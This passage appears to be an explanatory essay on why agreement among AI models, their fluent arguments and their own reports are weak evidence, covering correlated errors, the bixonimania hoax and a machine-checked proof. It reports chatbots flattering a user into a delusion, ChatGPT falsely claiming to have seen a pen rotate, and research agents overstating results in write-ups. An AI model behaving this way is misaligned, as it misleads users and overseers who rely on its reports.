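It is dangerous to treat agreement among the three leading models from different companies as three separate confirmations. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and their combined verdicts provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones made the panel more independent and slightly more accurate, but the three models alone were more accurate still, so they are the better choice for a user who wants the right answer.

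Averages over pairs can also hide the worst case, in which every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2 per cent), so no vote among them could have got those right. The correlations between pairs predicted that this would happen on only 2.3 per cent of problems. An error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong, and with only 17 cases, a few such errors would matter.

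#### Would a different family of models help?

The chance that two models both accept a false claim depends on how often each is wrong as well as on how far their errors overlap. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

*p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that only to 8.2 per cent, but halving each model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2 per cent.

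In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found much the same in practice. They read 15 open models' judgements of true and false claims from their activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. Joint acceptance rose slightly when they read the activations another way. When they used the models' written answers instead, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

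They also devised a test that needs no answer key. The tester asks each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they certainly share an error. But the test misses a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Gorbett and colleagues point out that a system trained to answer such pairs consistently will rarely contradict itself, however often it is wrong. As with Google's penalty, the training removes the visible sign of an error, here the contradiction, more readily than it corrects the error.

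Some models do fail independently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 within a group of other models. This does not contradict the results from other tests, but it means that a user has to measure independence on the task in question rather than infer it from the companies' names.

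Asking the same model repeatedly is an even weaker check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, by then an old model, answered each of a set of hard science questions 50 times. When at least 80 per cent of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. Across all the models tested, agreement correlated only weakly with being right.

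### A contaminated common source

Models can also share an error because they learned it from the same source. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, demonstrated this by inventing a disease. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in early 2024 she and her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review) describing "bixonimania", an eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens.

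In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the researcher lists the clues she left in her fake papers. The lead author's name means "the Lying Loser", and the university and its city do not exist. In the papers, she thanks colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and says outright that the study is made up.

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling people whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were responses to questions that used the invented name, which makes them less surprising. Others were responses to questions that only described symptoms, though Osmanovic Thunström says the chatbots first suggested more common conditions, such as allergies.

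The claim then appeared in a medical journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*. In one sentence of their discussion, they called bixonimania an emerging form of the condition and cited one of the preprints. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, the journal retracted the paper once the hoax came to light. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more credible, because a peer-reviewed article mentioned it. That is plausible, but she gives no figures from before and after the article was published.

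One strength of the design was that the disease's name had not existed before, so every mention of the disease had to come, directly or indirectly, from the team's own pages. A cautious person who asked three chatbots and then looked for a journal article would have found four apparent confirmations, all from the same source. The laboratories that followed the polywater recipe had confirmed one another in the same way.

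Following the citation would have exposed the error in minutes, so this mistake ranks as less dangerous than trusting agreement in general. But a dishonest author would have left out the jokes that made the hoax easy to spot. The experiment also tested chatbots from 2024, and nobody can repeat it with the same word because many accounts of the hoax are now online.

### User and system confirming each other

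In a long conversation, a user and a chatbot can together build false support for an idea. The New York Times, in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025), described Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that they had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the codes protecting the internet. He asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He began to let go of the belief when he described the idea to Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly false.

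The newspaper then had two other chatbots, one of them a version of Gemini, continue parts of the original conversation, and they responded much as ChatGPT had. The conversation therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of chatbot. It gave the system cues about what the user hoped to hear, much as Hull's posture gave Barnes cues about whether the voltage was on.

Blinding is the obvious remedy. The user can start a new conversation with a different system, present the idea as a stranger's and ask for its most serious errors. Deciding beforehand which answer would count as a refutation also helps, since people easily explain away criticism once they have read it. A warning alone may not be enough. One person developing a theory with a chatbot read a description of such false breakthroughs and recognised the situation, but carried on for a time on the grounds that the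 AI had only helped to organise the reasoning.

Experts can usually spot these theories quickly, and some of the theories add quantities with different units. But experts receive many of them and have little time to reply, so the people who most need an outside check may not get one.

### Fluent argument without evidence

AI models can very easily produce convincing explanations. In an experiment published in 2026, researchers customised language models to prioritise fringe papers about gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. The models gave fluent answers that contradicted the scientific consensus, and people outside the field struggled to tell that anything was wrong.

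Models can also be wrong in this way without tampering. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and scored their free-text answers separately for how well they addressed the question and for whether they were correct. Models that scored higher on addressing the question tended to score lower on correctness (a rank correlation of −0.46). Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were the right ones; the rest were wrong or did not exist.

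#### Agents that disregard their own results

AI agents can run experiments, but that doesn't guarantee that their conclusions will follow the evidence. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a simple example. A man asked ChatGPT what would happen if he held a pen level with both hands and let go of one end. It predicted that the free end would drop. He then did this on live video and easily kept the pen level with one hand. When he asked what had happened, ChatGPT answered, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected."

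Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for such failures in agents working on scientific problems, such as identifying the chemicals in a solution. They ran agents more than 25,000 times and labelled the steps in a sample of the records. The agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68 per cent of the sampled records and made untested claims in 53 per cent. Only 26 per cent showed an agent revising a belief after a result contradicted it.

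According to Science News, a record counted towards the 68 per cent if the agent ignored evidence even once, so the agents may have used most of the evidence they found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the records and was also one of the three models tested, alongside GPT-4o and GPT-OSS. All three are now well behind the best models. Human scientists also ignore evidence, as Einstein and de Haas did when they stopped looking for errors.

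In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents had to find out why a system was malfunctioning. They usually obtained the decisive observation, and they could revise their hypotheses in response to a single result. They could also pick out the decisive observation from a full record when someone told them what observations each possible cause would produce. But they could not work that out themselves. They lacked an adequate theory of the system, so they often repaired it without learning what had gone wrong.

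#### Reports that claim too much

For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, but both models' write-ups overstated the results. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, gives examples of similar overstatement. The system declared a hypothesis confirmed when the results could not be distinguished from noise. It also reported that a robot-control model was learning because its error on the training data had fallen from 0.37 to 0.09, although the model had never succeeded at the task.

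Readers who know the subject well are harder to persuade. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), a research digest, describes how Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers rated the agents' versions 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

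Newer models are better at some of this. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter about AI, describes a test in which an agent measures how a material conducts heat, using a simulator that may omit some of the real physics. When the simulator omitted some, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. To pass, they had to notice that the experiment disagreed with the theory they had been given, which most of the agents in the April study failed to do.

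Trusting a fluent argument is the least dangerous of these because all three kinds of check can expose a misleading one. Epoch AI found the exaggeration by comparing the write-ups with measured results. These checks don't protect someone who reads only the write-up.

### Where the comparison with instruments fails

A thermometer measures one quantity, so a correct reading in melting ice is some evidence that its next reading will be right. A language model answers questions about law, medicine and mathematics in the same confident style, and success in one area may not transfer to another. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92 per cent of the time on one set of comparisons and 71 per cent on another, which concerned the safety of responses. On Colombian law, the best model scored 0.905 on multiple-choice questions, but no model scored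 above 0.45 for correctness in free text. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but a lawyer who saw only the first score would be badly misled about the quality of the free-text answers.

An AI system also tends to supply both the reading and its interpretation. At El Azizia, the observer's log sheet survived, and 89 years later other people used it to question the figure. When an agent runs an experiment, chooses what to report and writes the summary, a reader may see only the summary. *Agon* traces its system's false successes to one part of the system relying on another's encouraging summary without going back to the raw logs. Keeping the logs and having someone else read them separates the reading from its interpretation again.

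AI models also change from version to version. OPERA's physicists could search three years of stored muon records for the date their cable came loose, because the detectors had stayed in place. Ding's data came from 53 participants in a university course who had not recorded the exact version of each model they used, and nobody can now recover those details. Ding repeated part of the study with dated versions and got a similar pattern, but a result about last year's model may be wrong about this year's, even if the name is the same.

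In other ways AI systems are much easier to test than the instruments of the past, as the experiments with missing images showed. Chen's main measurements on the 67 models cost about $111. A tester can change one word of a question and ask it again thousands of times, and each attempt starts with no record of the earlier ones unless someone supplies it. Many of the mistakes above last because people don't run these tests, although they could.

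### Understanding or a track record?

The philosopher Eamon Duede (2022), in *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the usual reasons for trusting instruments do not apply to deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Roughly, scientists can trust an instrument because people understand how its parts work and can check them. They trust human experts for reasons such as training and standing among people who can judge their work. A deep learning model is a machine that gives something like expert judgement, but Duede holds that neither kind of justification fits it. He thinks trust in deep learning needs its own justification, which philosophers have yet to work out, but he does not conclude that such trust is always unjustified.

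Others think a good track record is enough. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that people can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation they cannot follow in detail, as long as the process is reliable. Its past successes and failures are part of the evidence of its reliability. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) makes a similar case for medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and London thinks accuracy should matter more than explanation in AI too.

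Hacking's microscopists support this side, since they were right to believe much of what they saw before Abbe explained the image. We can also calculate how much a track record is worth. A system with an error rate of *p* would answer *n* checked questions without a mistake with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 questions and an error rate of 1 per cent, that probability is about 5 per cent. So a run of 300 correct answers is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent.

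But the result holds only for the same version of the system and for questions like those 300. Aspirin meets these conditions better than AI does, because the molecule has stayed the same. Doctors also don't rely on past success alone, because the best evidence about drugs comes from trials that compare them with a placebo, which are blank tests. A track record can therefore be enough for a narrow task that stays the same, if someone keeps checking the answers. Duede's doubts apply most strongly when a system gives new answers that nobody can check, and in those cases it also has no relevant track record.

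In a later paper, *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), Duede avoids the problem by distinguishing how people find an idea from how they justify it. He argues that if scientists get an idea from a network that nobody understands and then establish it by other means, the network's opacity does not weaken the result.

### A proof that does not rely on its author

The clearest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. To an outsider, someone announcing that they have solved the most famous problem in mathematics with a chatbot looks much like Brooks's case.

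The difference is that the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author of a Lean proof writes the definitions, the theorem and each step of the argument as code. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step does not, however persuasive it may be to a reader. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities report that they certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his own computer checks confirmed both this proof and a version of only 76,000 lines that had followed within a week.

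Nobody had to know how Claude found the argument, whether its explanations of its own reasoning were accurate or how often it had been right before. People still had to trust the kernel and the statement of the theorem. The kernel is small enough for people to examine, and other programs can double-check it. The statement mattered because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would not prove the hypothesis of 1859. It takes only a few lines, so mathematicians could compare it with the hypothesis without reading the other 17 million lines.

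The check establishes the theorem, but it isn't evidence that Claude is reliable on other questions. Few claims outside mathematics can be put in a form that a kernel can check. The claim that bixonimania exists, for example, could not. Computer programs come closest because people can run tests on them, but a program can pass a finite set of tests without doing its job. Developers were looking for this kind of shortcut in their models' written reasoning.
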